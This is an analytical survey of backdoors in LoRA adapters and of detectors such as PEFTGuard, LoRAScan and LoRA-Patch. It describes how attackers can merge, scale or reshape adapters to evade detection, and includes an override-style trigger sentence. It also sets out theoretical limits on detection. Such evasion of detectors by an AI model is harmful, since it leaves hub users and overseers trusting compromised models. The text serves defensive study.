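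A theorem known as Weyl's inequality limits how much merging can change the spectrum. Let C be the clean update, H the harmful one and λ the weight that the attacker gives to H. The merged update is C + λH, and each of its singular values satisfies

|σᵢ(C + λH) − σᵢ(C)| ≤ λσ₁(H).

Adding λH to an update moves none of its singular values by more than λσ₁(H), where σ₁(H) is the largest singular value of the harmful update H. This is because the addition changes the output for any input of length one by at most λσ₁(H). Singular values measure the lengths of such outputs, so they can't change by more than the outputs do.

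If the clean update has the even spectrum from earlier, (3, 3, 2, 2), and the harmful update has the lopsided one, (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5), then with λ = 0.1 no singular value can change by more than 0.8, so the largest stays between 2.2 and 3.8. The sum of the singular values can change by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it is at least 9. Concentration therefore can't exceed 3.8 / 9 = 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the clean update and 0.80 for the harmful one.

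The raw entries are limited in the same way. No entry of the merged matrix can differ from the corresponding clean entry by more than λσ₁(H), so PEFTGuard's input also gets closer to the clean input as λ shrinks. Its classification may still differ, because small changes spread over many entries can have a large effect on a neural network's output. The attack in the previous section exploited this sensitivity.

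Scaling down the harmful update to hide its effect on the spectrum also weakens its effect on the layer's output. For an input x, the merged update adds Cx + λHx to that output, so at λ = 0.1 the harmful term is a tenth of its full strength.

Whether the backdoor still works depends on how much of a push it needs. Suppose the clean adapter prefers the label "harmful" for some message by 2 points, and at full weight the backdoor adds 10 points to "harmless". At a weight of 0.1, the backdoor adds 1 point and fails. At 0.3, it adds 3 points and succeeds completely, because the model outputs whichever label has the higher score. (In a real model the layers interact, so the effect isn't exactly proportional to λ.)

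Merging is therefore useful to an attacker only if some merging weight is large enough for the backdoor to work and small enough for the adapter to pass the detector. If a spectral detector passes the clean adapter by some margin, Weyl's inequality guarantees that it will also pass the merged adapter at some small enough weight, but not that the backdoor will work at that weight.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, measured how attack success depends on the weight. They used four public adapters: one that judges whether a chatbot's replies are safe, a general chatbot, one that masks personal information and one that answers medical questions. The table gives the attack success rate after plain weighted averaging of a clean and a harmful adapter.

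| Weight of the harmful adapter | Safety judge | Chatbot | Personal information | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 13% | 29% | 28% |
| Medium | 39% | 52% | 57% | 48% |
| High | 83% | 80% | 77% | 68% |

Attack success fell steadily as the weight fell, as expected from the arithmetic. Accidental activations, in which an incomplete trigger or no trigger at all produces the attacker's output, also fell, from an average of 31 per cent at the high weight to 6 per cent at the low one. A weaker backdoor is thus less useful to the attacker, but a tester is also less likely to discover it by chance.

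### Did merging fool PEFTGuard?

When Chen and colleagues used a more selective merging method, PEFTGuard flagged none of the merged adapters for any of the four targets, while LLMScan, a detector that runs the model, flagged between 22 and 89 per cent. The merged adapters had attack success rates of 67 to 82 per cent. They also did the advertised job slightly better than the original adapters on the two tasks with the clearest accuracy measures, judging safety and masking personal information. By the three conditions for a successful attack, this attack succeeded more fully than the one Sun and colleagues ran on their own detector.

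But the experiment doesn't show that merging caused PEFTGuard to miss the backdoors. Chen and colleagues give no PEFTGuard result for the harmful adapters before merging. PEFTGuard might have missed those too, since it missed almost every backdoored adapter in some of its developers' own tests with unfamiliar triggers. It also flagged none of the clean adapters in this experiment, so it may have labelled every file benign regardless of its contents. Chen and colleagues suggest that merging makes the backdoor hard to isolate in the weights. That is plausible, but a detector that didn't work on these adapters even before merging would also have flagged none of them.

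For LLMScan, they do provide a comparison. The table gives its AUROC on harmful adapters before merging and on the merged versions.

| Target adapter | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Safety judge | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Chatbot | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Personal information | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Medical questions | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Merging made detection harder in all four cases. In three of them, the AUROC fell by only about 0.07, and LLMScan was already unreliable on the chatbot before merging. The large fall for medical questions may exaggerate the effect of merging, because two other harmful adapters for that task had AUROCs of only 0.67 and 0.68 even without merging.

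LLMScan's detection rates are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues report that LLMScan classified 93 per cent of clean adapters and 72 per cent of merged ones correctly for the safety judge, but elsewhere they give its overall accuracy on merged adapters as 71 per cent. An overall accuracy can't be lower than both rates it averages, so these figures must come from different tests. The same problem affects the adapter that masks personal information, with rates of 86 and 89 per cent but an overall accuracy of 79 per cent. LLMScan may therefore catch fewer merged adapters than the range of 22 to 89 per cent implies.

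A fair test of merging would run PEFTGuard on three groups with the same task, trigger and rank: the harmful adapters before merging, the merged versions, and merges of two clean adapters. The last group matters because merging may leave traces in the weights, and a detector trained without merged adapters could treat those traces as a sign of either a backdoor or a clean adapter. If PEFTGuard detected the harmful adapters before merging but missed them afterwards, merging would be the likely reason.

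A hub has one advantage against this attack that none of the four weight-based detectors uses. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker downloads a popular public adapter, adds a backdoor and publishes the result, so the hub may still have the original. Subtracting the original from a simple merge leaves

(C + λH) − C = λH.

The factor λ makes the harmful update smaller but doesn't change its concentration or entropy, because it cancels out of every singular value's share of the total. A detector that examined this difference would therefore measure the harmful update's own concentration and entropy, however little of it the attacker had mixed in. After a more selective merge, the difference would not be an exact copy of H, but it would still contain everything the attacker had changed.

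The hub would first have to find the original among hundreds of thousands of files. It would also need examples of harmless differences, since people often publish improved versions of other people's adapters. An attacker could avoid the comparison by training a new clean adapter and never publishing it. The attacker would lose much of the convenience of starting from someone else's popular adapter, but training a new one takes little compute.

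## Do defences that run or repair the adapter hold up better?

An attacker can shape an adapter's weights to hide a backdoor from a detector that reads them, but the trigger must still change the model's output for the backdoor to be useful. A defender who runs the adapter can look for that change, but finding an input that reveals it is difficult. Microsoft notes in its work on scanning language models that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so a scanner can't assume anything about the trigger. It also can't try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 262,144 word fragments, as in Google's small Gemma 3 model, there are about 18 quadrillion phrases of three fragments.

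Defenders have tried testing phrases that might resemble the trigger, looking for faint effects on ordinary inputs, screening each prompt as it arrives, and repairing the adapter without finding the trigger. An informed attacker may be able to counter each of these defences, because changes to the weights can weaken behavioural evidence too. For example, merging made LLMScan less reliable.

### Testing phrases that might resemble the trigger

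Lelle built a detector that runs the model, for the same hijacking classifiers as the one-number weight detector. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of 60 known hijacking attempts and records how often the adapter then labels them harmless, which takes 1,260 runs of the model per adapter. It then computes the mean attack rate, which is the average over all 21 phrases, and the outlier gap, which is the highest single-phrase rate minus that average.

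The two statistics detect different kinds of backdoor. In one adapter with a fairly weak backdoor, the best phrase worked 53 per cent of the time and the average was 9 per cent, a gap of 44 points. In an adapter with a strong backdoor, many related phrases also worked, which raised the average to 32 per cent. No phrase worked more than 2 per cent of the time on a clean adapter.

The full list contained the trigger, five other references to the same series of standards, and 15 unrelated phrases. Lelle tested it on the 30 backdoored and four clean adapters used for the weight detector, with thresholds set just high enough to flag none of the clean ones.

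| Phrases tested | Backdoors caught by the gap | Backdoors caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Trigger removed | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Trigger and related references removed | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The detector needs something close to the trigger, though not the exact trigger. All the adapters it missed had weak backdoors. They came from groups with average attack success rates between 31 and 56 per cent, which may still be enough to get past a filter.

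Detection was much worse with a different trigger. Lelle trained three adapters to respond to a sentence claiming that an administrator had authorised an override, and these backdoors worked between 67 and 90 per cent of the time. When the list contained the trigger or close variants, the gap was between 62 and 83 points. Without them, it was between 1.9 and 3.1 points, too close to the clean adapter's 2.9 to distinguish the backdoored adapters from it. The mean clearly caught two of the three, and the third was right at the threshold. The first backdoor had been easier to find because it also responded weakly to citations of other standards, while this one responded to almost nothing except its own trigger.

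The thresholds are also fragile. The detector flags an adapter if the gap exceeds 2.5 points, and each of the 60 messages counts for 1.7 points, so two mistakes with the same phrase can be enough to flag it. The clean adapter in the second experiment would have been falsely flagged when Lelle tested it with the full list of 45 phrases, because its gap was 3.1 points. A longer list covers more triggers but also makes a chance outlier more likely.

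### Does the behavioural test work on other models?

The behavioural detector transferred to new base models much better than the weight statistic. Lelle kept the thresholds from the small Qwen model and used phrases related to the trigger.

| Base model | Backdoored adapters caught by behaviour | Clean adapters flagged by behaviour | AUROC of the weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 | 1.000 |
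| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0.56 |

This makes sense, because an attack success rate means the same thing in every model, while the normal size of an update varies between models. But the behavioural tests on the two new models included only one clean adapter per model, so they provide very little evidence about false alarms. In a comment posted alongside the paper, Lelle reports that the weight statistic's AUROC returned to 1.000 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the statistic doesn't simply get worse as models grow.

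The Llama result also involved some luck. The trigger was "per" followed by a reference to a standards document. The Qwen model responded to the name of the standards series, but the Llama model responded mainly to "per". Even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" activated the backdoor at least 85 per cent of the time, because the model splits that word into fragments and the first is "per". Many phrases on the list happened to start with the same fragment, including some that Lelle had chosen as unrelated to the trigger.

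Lelle did not test an attacker who knows the list, but expects that one could choose a trigger outside it. The second trigger supports this, although Lelle didn't choose it to evade the detector. Such an attacker wouldn't have to shape the weights. A defender could keep the list secret and change it often, but this helps only if the list happens to contain something near the trigger.

The defender also has to know which wrong answer to count. The dangerous mistake is obvious for a filter with two labels, but the attacker's goal for a chatbot or a coding assistant could be almost anything.

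Searching for a trigger would avoid the need for the fixed list. Lelle tried a search that starts with 64 random phrases and keeps changes that push the adapter towards "harmless". The search separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones. This is encouraging, but six adapters are far too few to show that a search would find a well-chosen trigger.

### What a language model can find in the weights and outputs

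A backdoor may also leave a faint trace when the trigger is absent. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra either a one-page summary of a weight change or a comparison of the outputs before and after the change. GPT-6 Astra also received six example tasks and a short brief on what the change was supposed to do, and had to judge whether the change did anything else that mattered for security.

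Bulut fine-tuned a small Gemma model to write code for web requests. The main backdoor made the code contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" when the prompt contained a secret project name. The weight page had two tables, the first of which listed the words most closely tied to the strongest directions of the weight changes. For the second, single word fragments from the example answers were fed into the old and new versions of the model's last feed-forward block, and the table listed the words that the new version favoured. On one backdoored model's page, a row showed that the new weights favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". No such row appeared for any of 22 clean fine-tuned models.

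The output comparison ran the base model and the changed model on the six tasks with their correct answers, without the trigger. A script then listed words that were at least twice as likely in the changed model as in the base model at the same point in three or more tasks. This took only 12 passes through the models.

| Models reviewed | Flagged from the weight page | Flagged from the output comparison |
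|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers fine-tuned | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The verdicts on the fully fine-tuned models did depend on the evidence. The reviewer described the change correctly in all 40 cases. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the new address, but flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. It flagged only one of the 47 when the brief said that the new address was intended. None of the four weight-based detectors can tell an intended change from an unintended one.

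The weight page failed on the LoRA adapters because these adapters changed only attention, which left the second table empty. The backdoor still affected the output because the altered attention sent different information into the unchanged feed-forward layers. The script didn't detect this because it fed isolated fragments to the last feed-forward layer and never ran attention. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for seven of the 48 backdoored adapters, but the reviewer flagged none of them.

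Most public adapters also change the feed-forward matrices, so the second table would usually not be empty. Bulut did not test such adapters, and the result doesn't show that LoRA weights are unreadable in general.

The output comparison worked without the trigger because the backdoor also slightly changed the adapter's behaviour on ordinary inputs. Suppose the base model gives the wrong address a probability of 0.05 per cent and the backdoored adapter raises this to 1 per cent. The adapter will still nearly always write the correct address, so an ordinary accuracy test will probably miss the change, even though the wrong address is now twenty times as likely.

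All six tasks asked for web requests, which is where this backdoor acts. A defender whose examples included no web requests would have been much less likely to see the leak. The weight page also did poorly on backdoors it wasn't designed for. Using it, the reviewer flagged six of 15 models that added a request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address.

Bulut tested neither method against an adaptive attacker. To evade the output comparison, an attacker would need a backdoor that leaks less when the trigger is absent. Nobody has measured how much that would reduce attack success for these adapters.

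### Waiting for the trigger to arrive

LoRAScan leaves the adapter in use and checks every prompt before the model answers. The attacker eventually has to send the trigger, or wait for a user to type it, so the defender doesn't have to guess it in advance.

In a LoRA update, A first compresses the layer's input to a short list of numbers. LoRAScan measures the size of that list at each position in the prompt. Obidov and colleagues expected a trigger to cause a spike at a few positions, so they score each update by

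s = M × ln(1 + M / ā),

where M is the largest size in the prompt and ā is the average. If all ten positions in a prompt have size 2, the score is 2 × ln 2 = 1.4. If one of them rises to 6, the average becomes 2.4 and the score 7.5.

Before deployment, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5 per cent of updates whose scores vary least, or about 11 in an adapter with 224 updates. It then rejects any prompt whose average score on these updates, adjusted for their normal range, is unusually high. Monitoring the selected updates caught 98.5 per cent of triggered prompts, compared with 81.2 per cent for all updates and 54.9 per cent for a random 5 per cent.

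These figures come from 75 backdoored adapters on five base models, with five kinds of attack. The attackers wanted the model to answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or insert negative remarks. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and each check took about 30 milliseconds.

LoRAScan also rejected 3.4 per cent of prompts without a trigger, or about one in 29. Obidov and colleagues had set the threshold to reject about one in 1,000 if scores followed a bell curve, so the scores of real prompts evidently vary more than that curve predicts. A chatbot user might tolerate an occasional refusal, but a company that processes thousands of documents a day would have to deal with many every day. Still, rejecting a prompt by mistake does less harm than discarding a useful adapter.

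No one has measured how well LoRAScan holds up against an attacker who prepares for it. Such an attacker would need a backdoor that works without unusual spikes in the monitored updates. The score depends only on A, so the attacker could also change it by splitting the same update differently between B and A. Multiplying all of A by a constant would make no difference, because the adjustment for normal range cancels it. A defender could prevent such changes by first converting every adapter's B and A to a standard form, but LoRAScan's accuracy would then need to be measured again.

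### Steering a suspect adapter

In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to weaken backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Their method acts while the model runs, and it builds on the finding that a model's internal activity differs consistently between harmful and harmless requests. At each layer, they subtract the average activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones to get a refusal direction.

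On a Llama model, a clean adapter's refusal direction stayed fairly close to the base model's, while those of five backdoored adapters moved much further away. LoRA-Patch therefore adds a fixed vector to the activations in the last eight layers, mostly along the base model's refusal direction, with a smaller component that adjusts for the suspect adapter. The method changes no weights, needs no trigger, and takes less than 20 seconds to prepare.

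It reduced the backdoors' success but left them dangerous. The table gives averages over five attacks on adapters trained to solve maths problems.

| Base model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

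At a success rate of 39 per cent, an attacker who tries five different harmful requests would get at least one answer 92 per cent of the time, if the attempts were independent. On a second task, which tests common sense, attack success on Mistral fell only from 78.6 to 71.1 per cent. A stronger push reduces attack success further but also lowers accuracy more. For one attack on Llama 3, it lowered attack success from 22 to 10 per cent and maths accuracy from 72 to 66 per cent.

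Huo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and prepares adapters whose refusal directions stay closer to the base model's. This removes much of the difference that LoRA-Patch uses. The averages over the five attacks on Llama 3 are as follows.

| Adapter | Attack success without the patch | Attack success with the patch | Accuracy without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 79.0% | 35.4% | 71.4% |
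| Backdoor prepared for LoRA-Patch | 79.2% | 62.2% | 72.7% |

The preparation did not lower attack success or accuracy, and it removed more than half of the patch's benefit. Huo and colleagues calculate that the patch's average relative reduction in attack success fell from 56 to 22 per cent. They tested only one version of this attack, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

Some benefit may have remained because the patch's push towards refusal comes mainly from the base model, which the attacker can't change. The patch still pushes towards refusal even if the attacker hides the difference between the two refusal directions. Because it works by pushing towards refusal, LoRA-Patch would probably do little against a backdoor unrelated to refusal, such as one that changes a web address or mislabels a message.

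### Repairing every adapter

A defender could also repair every adapter before use, without first deciding which ones are backdoored. An attacker would then gain nothing from passing a detector.

Sun and colleagues tried three repairs alongside PEFTGuard. Two retrained the adapter. One of these reduced attack success to 9.8 per cent and left accuracy at 93.9 per cent, while the other removed the backdoor completely but left accuracy at only 64.6 per cent. The third, fine-mixing, blends the suspect weights with clean ones and gave the best compromise, with attack success of 7.2 per cent and accuracy of 96.1 per cent. A clean film-review adapter gives the attacker's answer by mistake about 4.6 per cent of the time, so 7.2 per cent would be close to a full repair on a similar task.

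In the simplest kind of mixing, the clean weights are those of the base model. If the defender keeps a fraction t of the adapted weights, the result is

(1 − t)W₀ + t(W₀ + ΔW) = W₀ + tΔW.

Running the original adapter at reduced strength weakens both the backdoor and the useful skill, so it helps only if the backdoor fails before the skill does, or if further training on clean data can restore the skill.

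Studies disagree about how well further training works on its own. Huo and colleagues found that it hardly helped. On Llama 3, average attack success was 76.8 per cent before retraining and 78.4 per cent afterwards. Obidov and colleagues found that it reduced average attack success from 97.4 to 9.1 per cent. Huo and colleagues' retraining took only 49 seconds, which may have been too brief. They also tested only backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, while Obidov and colleagues included backdoors with other goals, for which retraining usually worked better.

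Retraining can also do harm that an average conceals. For backdoors that made Llama 3 answer harmful requests, Obidov and colleagues found that retraining reduced the success rate with the trigger from 86 to 52 per cent, but raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered without the trigger from 3 to 52 per cent. The trigger no longer made a difference because the model had become just as unsafe without it.

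Repairing every adapter would mostly harm honest users, since nearly all public adapters are presumably clean. Huo and colleagues applied LoRA-Patch to clean adapters and found that maths accuracy fell by 0.3 points on Llama 3 and 1.7 points on Mistral, and rose by 0.7 points on Llama 3.1. These losses are small, but a typical public adapter also offers only small gains. The most obvious side effect of pushing a model towards refusal is that it might refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and maths problems are unlikely to reveal this.

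Repairing only suspicious adapters would leave most honest users' adapters unchanged. It would also make false alarms less harmful, because a wrongly flagged adapter would lose a little accuracy instead of being removed from the site. The defender could then lower the detection threshold and catch more backdoors. But any backdoored adapter that evades the detector would also go unrepaired.

An attacker can prepare for a published repair by applying it to candidate adapters in private and releasing one whose backdoor survives. The LoRA-Patch experiment shows that this can work. Sun and colleagues aimed their adaptive attacks at the detector and not at the three repairs, so the figures for retraining and fine-mixing apply to attackers who did not expect those repairs. The repairs could well do worse against a prepared attacker, since one backdoor attack on image classifiers survived all nine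 attempted repairs.

Mixing might still make attacks harder when combined with a weight-based detector. A backdoor that has to work at half strength may need a larger or more concentrated update, which could make it easier to detect. Weakening the update to pass the detector would make the backdoor less likely to survive mixing. No published experiment on adapters appears to have tested an attack against both defences at once.

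## Is there a limit to what any detector can do, and who gains from an arms race?

A detector can separate clean adapters from backdoored ones only as far as its measurements differ between the two groups. This limits its detection rate, and more training cannot raise that limit. An adaptive attacker tries to lower the limit by making the two groups look more alike.

### A ceiling on detection

Suppose a detector sorts adapters by how concentrated their spectra are. In this invented example, the two groups overlap a good deal.

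| Concentration | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 25% | −25 points |
| Medium | 35% | 30% | −5 points |
| High | 15% | 45% | +30 points |

If the detector flags every adapter with high concentration, it catches 45 per cent of the backdoored ones and has a false positive rate of 15 per cent, a gap of 30 points. If it also flags those with medium concentration, it catches 75 per cent, but the false positive rate rises to 50 per cent and the gap shrinks to 25 points. No other rule can beat 30 points, because only the bottom row has more backdoored adapters than clean ones.

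The same reasoning works for any measurement. Let c(x) and b(x) be the shares of clean and backdoored adapters with the measurement x, and let S be the set of measurements that the detector flags. Then

detection rate − false positive rate = Σ [b(x) − c(x)], summed over every x in S.

The sum is largest when S contains every x for which b(x) is greater than c(x), and nothing else. This largest value is the total variation distance between the two groups:

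TV = ½ Σ |b(x) − c(x)|, summed over every x.

The half is there because the positive and negative differences are equal in total, and only the positive ones count. The distance is 0 if the groups look identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It follows that

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

At a distance of 0.3, a detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate can catch at most 31 per cent of backdoored adapters, and it may catch far fewer. In the table, where the distance is also 0.3, such a detector could flag only one in 15 of the adapters with high concentration, so it would catch 3 per cent of the backdoored ones. To catch 31 per cent, it would need a measurement result that occurs in 31 per cent of backdoored adapters but only 1 per cent of clean ones.

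The distance also limits AUROC to ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.755 at a distance of 0.3. We can reverse this formula to estimate how far apart the groups are before anyone tries to evade detection. Z-PEFT had AUROCs between 0.910 and 0.989 on four attacks it hadn't trained on. Ignoring sampling error, the distance was at least 0.58 for the hardest of these attacks and 0.85 for the easiest. An attacker would have to close most of that distance to bring the ceiling down to 31 per cent.

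The distance between clean and backdoored adapters depends on what the detector measures. Discarding information can reduce it but never increase it. Z-PEFT uses only singular values, so its distance would be zero if those values had the same distribution in backdoored adapters as in clean ones. The distance between complete files would still be 1, and the ceiling 100 per cent, because no file can belong to both groups if "clean" means having no working backdoor. A detector that reads every weight may still fail, but only because finding the difference among millions of numbers is too hard.

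### How much strength must the attacker give up?

An attacker wants to make the distance as small as possible while the backdoor still works and the adapter still does its job. Let D(s) be the smallest distance an attacker can achieve with an attack success rate of at least s. D(s) can't fall as s rises, because any adapter that meets a requirement of 80 per cent also meets one of 50 per cent. It could rise steeply, in which case strong backdoors are always detectable, or stay close to zero until s is nearly 100 per cent.

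Nobody has measured this curve for adapters. In the attacks on PEFTGuard, attack success fell as evasion rose, but those results cover only one detector, and another might have caught the adapters that passed. A small distance is therefore much harder to establish than a large one. The distance must be at least the gap between any detector's detection rate and its false positive rate, but one detector's failure is little evidence that the distance is small.

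The TrojAI programme, which tested detectors on whole models in a series of rounds, provides some evidence about weak backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compared strong backdoors with ones that had turned out too weak for the official tests. In question-answering models, the strong backdoors scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the weak ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05 on the weak ones. The results were less reassuring in a round on large language models, where four detectors with a perfect AUROC on strong backdoors varied widely on 12 models with weaker ones, and the worst result was close to guessing.

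Weakening a backdoor therefore doesn't reliably hide it, at least when the attacker does nothing else. These backdoors were weak by accident, and an attacker who deliberately weakened one to make it look ordinary might hide it better.

### The contest as a game

In a minimax game, one side tries to minimise a quantity that the other tries to maximise. Here the quantity is the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. The attacker chooses how to make adapters whose backdoors succeed at a rate of at least s, and the defender chooses a detector:

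min over attacks, max over detectors (detection rate − false positive rate) = D(s).

In this order, the defender moves last and responds to a known attack with the best possible detector. If the attacker moves last instead, the gap is never larger and can be much smaller. Suppose an attacker can hide a backdoor in either the attention matrices or the feed-forward matrices, and the defender has time to check only one set. The defender always catches the backdoor if it moves last, but never does if it moves first, because the attacker can then use the set that the defender doesn't check.

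On a public hub, an attacker can adapt a file to the current detector before uploading it. The published file then stays the same, while the hub can improve its detector and scan the file again. Attackers therefore have the advantage with new uploads and defenders with old ones, although users may have downloaded a malicious file many times before the next scan.

In the long run, the outcome depends on D(s). If strong backdoors always leave a large distance, a defender who keeps retraining can keep recovering, and attackers will run out of ways to evade detection. If they don't, retraining eventually stops helping.

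Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues (2022), in *Game of Trojans*, analysed a contest like this for image classifiers. Their detector runs a model on random inputs and judges it by its outputs. The attacker and the detector improve in turn, and the attacker knows the detector's parameters. *Game of Trojans* proves that, at the solution of the game, clean and backdoored models have identically distributed outputs on the random inputs. The best detector can then only give every model a one-half probability of being backdoored.

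The proof covers only the part of the attacker's objective that concerns detection. It therefore assumes that evading the detector doesn't weaken the backdoor or reduce accuracy, and a defender would want to know whether that is true. The assumption is more plausible for a detector that tests the model on random inputs than for one that examines its weights. Random inputs almost never contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can behave normally on all of them. A weight-based detector examines the same weights that produce the backdoor, so changing them to evade detection could weaken it.

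In a later paper with the same short title, *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu, Xu and colleagues (2024) defend the assumption by counting parameters. A model usually has many more parameters than its detector, which should leave the attacker room to meet every aim at once. For adapters, whether this holds depends on the detector. A rank-16 adapter that changes the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 8.4 million parameters, far more than the 49,152 weights in Z-PEFT's logistic regression. PEFTGuard takes more than a billion values as input, so the argument is weaker there.

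A detector had an AUROC of at least 0.94 against ordinary backdoors on three image datasets and one speech dataset. Its AUROC fell to between 0 and 0.04 when the attacker moved last, and was between 0.28 and 0.88 when the defender retrained last.

The proof predicts an AUROC of 0.5, because the outputs would be identical. An AUROC of zero means the ranking was reversed, as with PEFTGuard on AdaLoRA adapters. The attackers had beaten one detector without making their models indistinguishable from clean ones, which probably explains why retraining recovered so much. Evasion also sometimes reduced clean accuracy, by roughly nine points on the speech dataset.

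### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

A detector that reads the whole file is limited by computation. Cryptography depends on the same kind of limit. When a message is encrypted with a public key, an eavesdropper can see enough to determine the message in principle, but recovering it would take far too long.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some classifiers can contain backdoors protected in this way. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. They give separate results for a defender who can only query the model and one who can inspect all of it.

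| | Defender can only query the model | Defender has the full model and its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types, both built on random features |
| What the attacker controls | The whole model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in networks are hard |
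| Result | The defender can't find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | The defender can't tell the backdoored model from an honest one |

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. They recommend research on defences that don't depend on detection, though they show that some of their backdoors survive further training.

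Neither theorem directly covers a low-rank adapter on a public base model. The theorem about queries doesn't limit what a hub can learn from the weights, because the hub has the adapter file. That theorem could limit detectors that judge outputs alone, but it assumes the attacker can alter the model freely. A LoRA adapter can only add a low-rank change to existing matrices, and nobody appears to have shown that the theorem's backdoor can be built that way.

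The result about full access matches the hub's position better, but it applies to two much simpler kinds of model, classifiers trained on random transformations of the input and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker hides the backdoor in the random parts of these models. In LoRA, the base model is public and fixed, so the attacker can't have tampered with its randomness. The matrix A starts from random numbers, but training changes them, and B starts at zero. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to LoRA, but that doesn't show that undetectable adapters are impossible.

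The hub's task is harder than the one in the theorem in one respect. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a backdoored model with the output of one known training algorithm. A hub accepts adapters that people have trained in many different ways, so a malicious adapter has a wider range of harmless ones to resemble.

### Does poisoned training data give the attacker this protection?

Most people who backdoor adapters train them on poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that this method can't produce truly undetectable backdoors, because existing defences can find the statistical traces it leaves. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related result about reconstructing the trigger rule, which determines whether an input sets off the backdoor.

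Suppose the rule reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. The attacker's training procedure then learns the rule from those examples, since it produces a model that responds to the right inputs, including new ones. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a copy about as accurate as the attacker's. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

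Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The triggers were lists of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the attacker's models were 86 to 94 per cent accurate on new lists, and the defender's reconstructions were 85 to 93 per cent accurate. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that is very hard to learn, both sides did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule. For three published attacks with triggers based on sentence structure, style or word patterns, the two sides' average accuracies differed by no more than two points.

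This would help a hub after an attack, when its logs might contain triggered inputs. It would help much less beforehand, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried to obtain them by running PICCOLO, an older detector that searches for triggers, on the backdoored models. This worked well when the trigger was one or two secret strings, but when ten strings all had to appear together, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also doesn't show that a defender can detect whether an adapter has a backdoor.

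Shaping an adapter to pass a detector wouldn't obviously get around Kaneko's result, as long as the shaping uses no extra information about the trigger. The result wouldn't cover an attacker who writes the rule directly into the weights.

Kaneko also summarises two theorems from *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025). The theorems concern a game in which the attacker chooses a backdoored function from some class and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, much as LoRAScan tries to do. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, an efficient defence exists. For the class of all circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists, assuming it is possible to scramble a program so that it still runs but conceals how it works. The functions an adapter can add to a fixed language model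 form a narrower class than all circuits. It is unknown whether that class is efficiently learnable, so neither theorem settles whether an efficient defence exists for adapters.

### What a long contest between detectors found

TrojAI began in 2020 and gave research teams new collections of clean and backdoored models in each round. The organisers kept the test models secret and ran the submitted detectors themselves. They did not test the detectors against an informed attacker, but their results show how fragile a detector can be even without one.

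Many detectors overfit their training models. In one image-classification round, a team submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the training models but poorly on unseen ones. Its next detector did worse on the training models but better on unseen ones. Reese and colleagues also tested detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, and many that had done well in their own round did badly in the others. Some teams' detectors did transfer better as the programme went on.

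The detectors could also be sensitive to their own settings. One of them, which had an AUROC of 0.987, was retrained with 128 values of a single setting and tested on 119 models each time. About 10 per cent of the verdicts were wrong (1,559 of 15,232). The values that led to right and wrong verdicts overlapped so much that no range was clearly safe. These tests changed only the detector, not the suspect models, so they don't measure evasion. But they suggest that some verdicts depend on arbitrary choices by the detector's developer.

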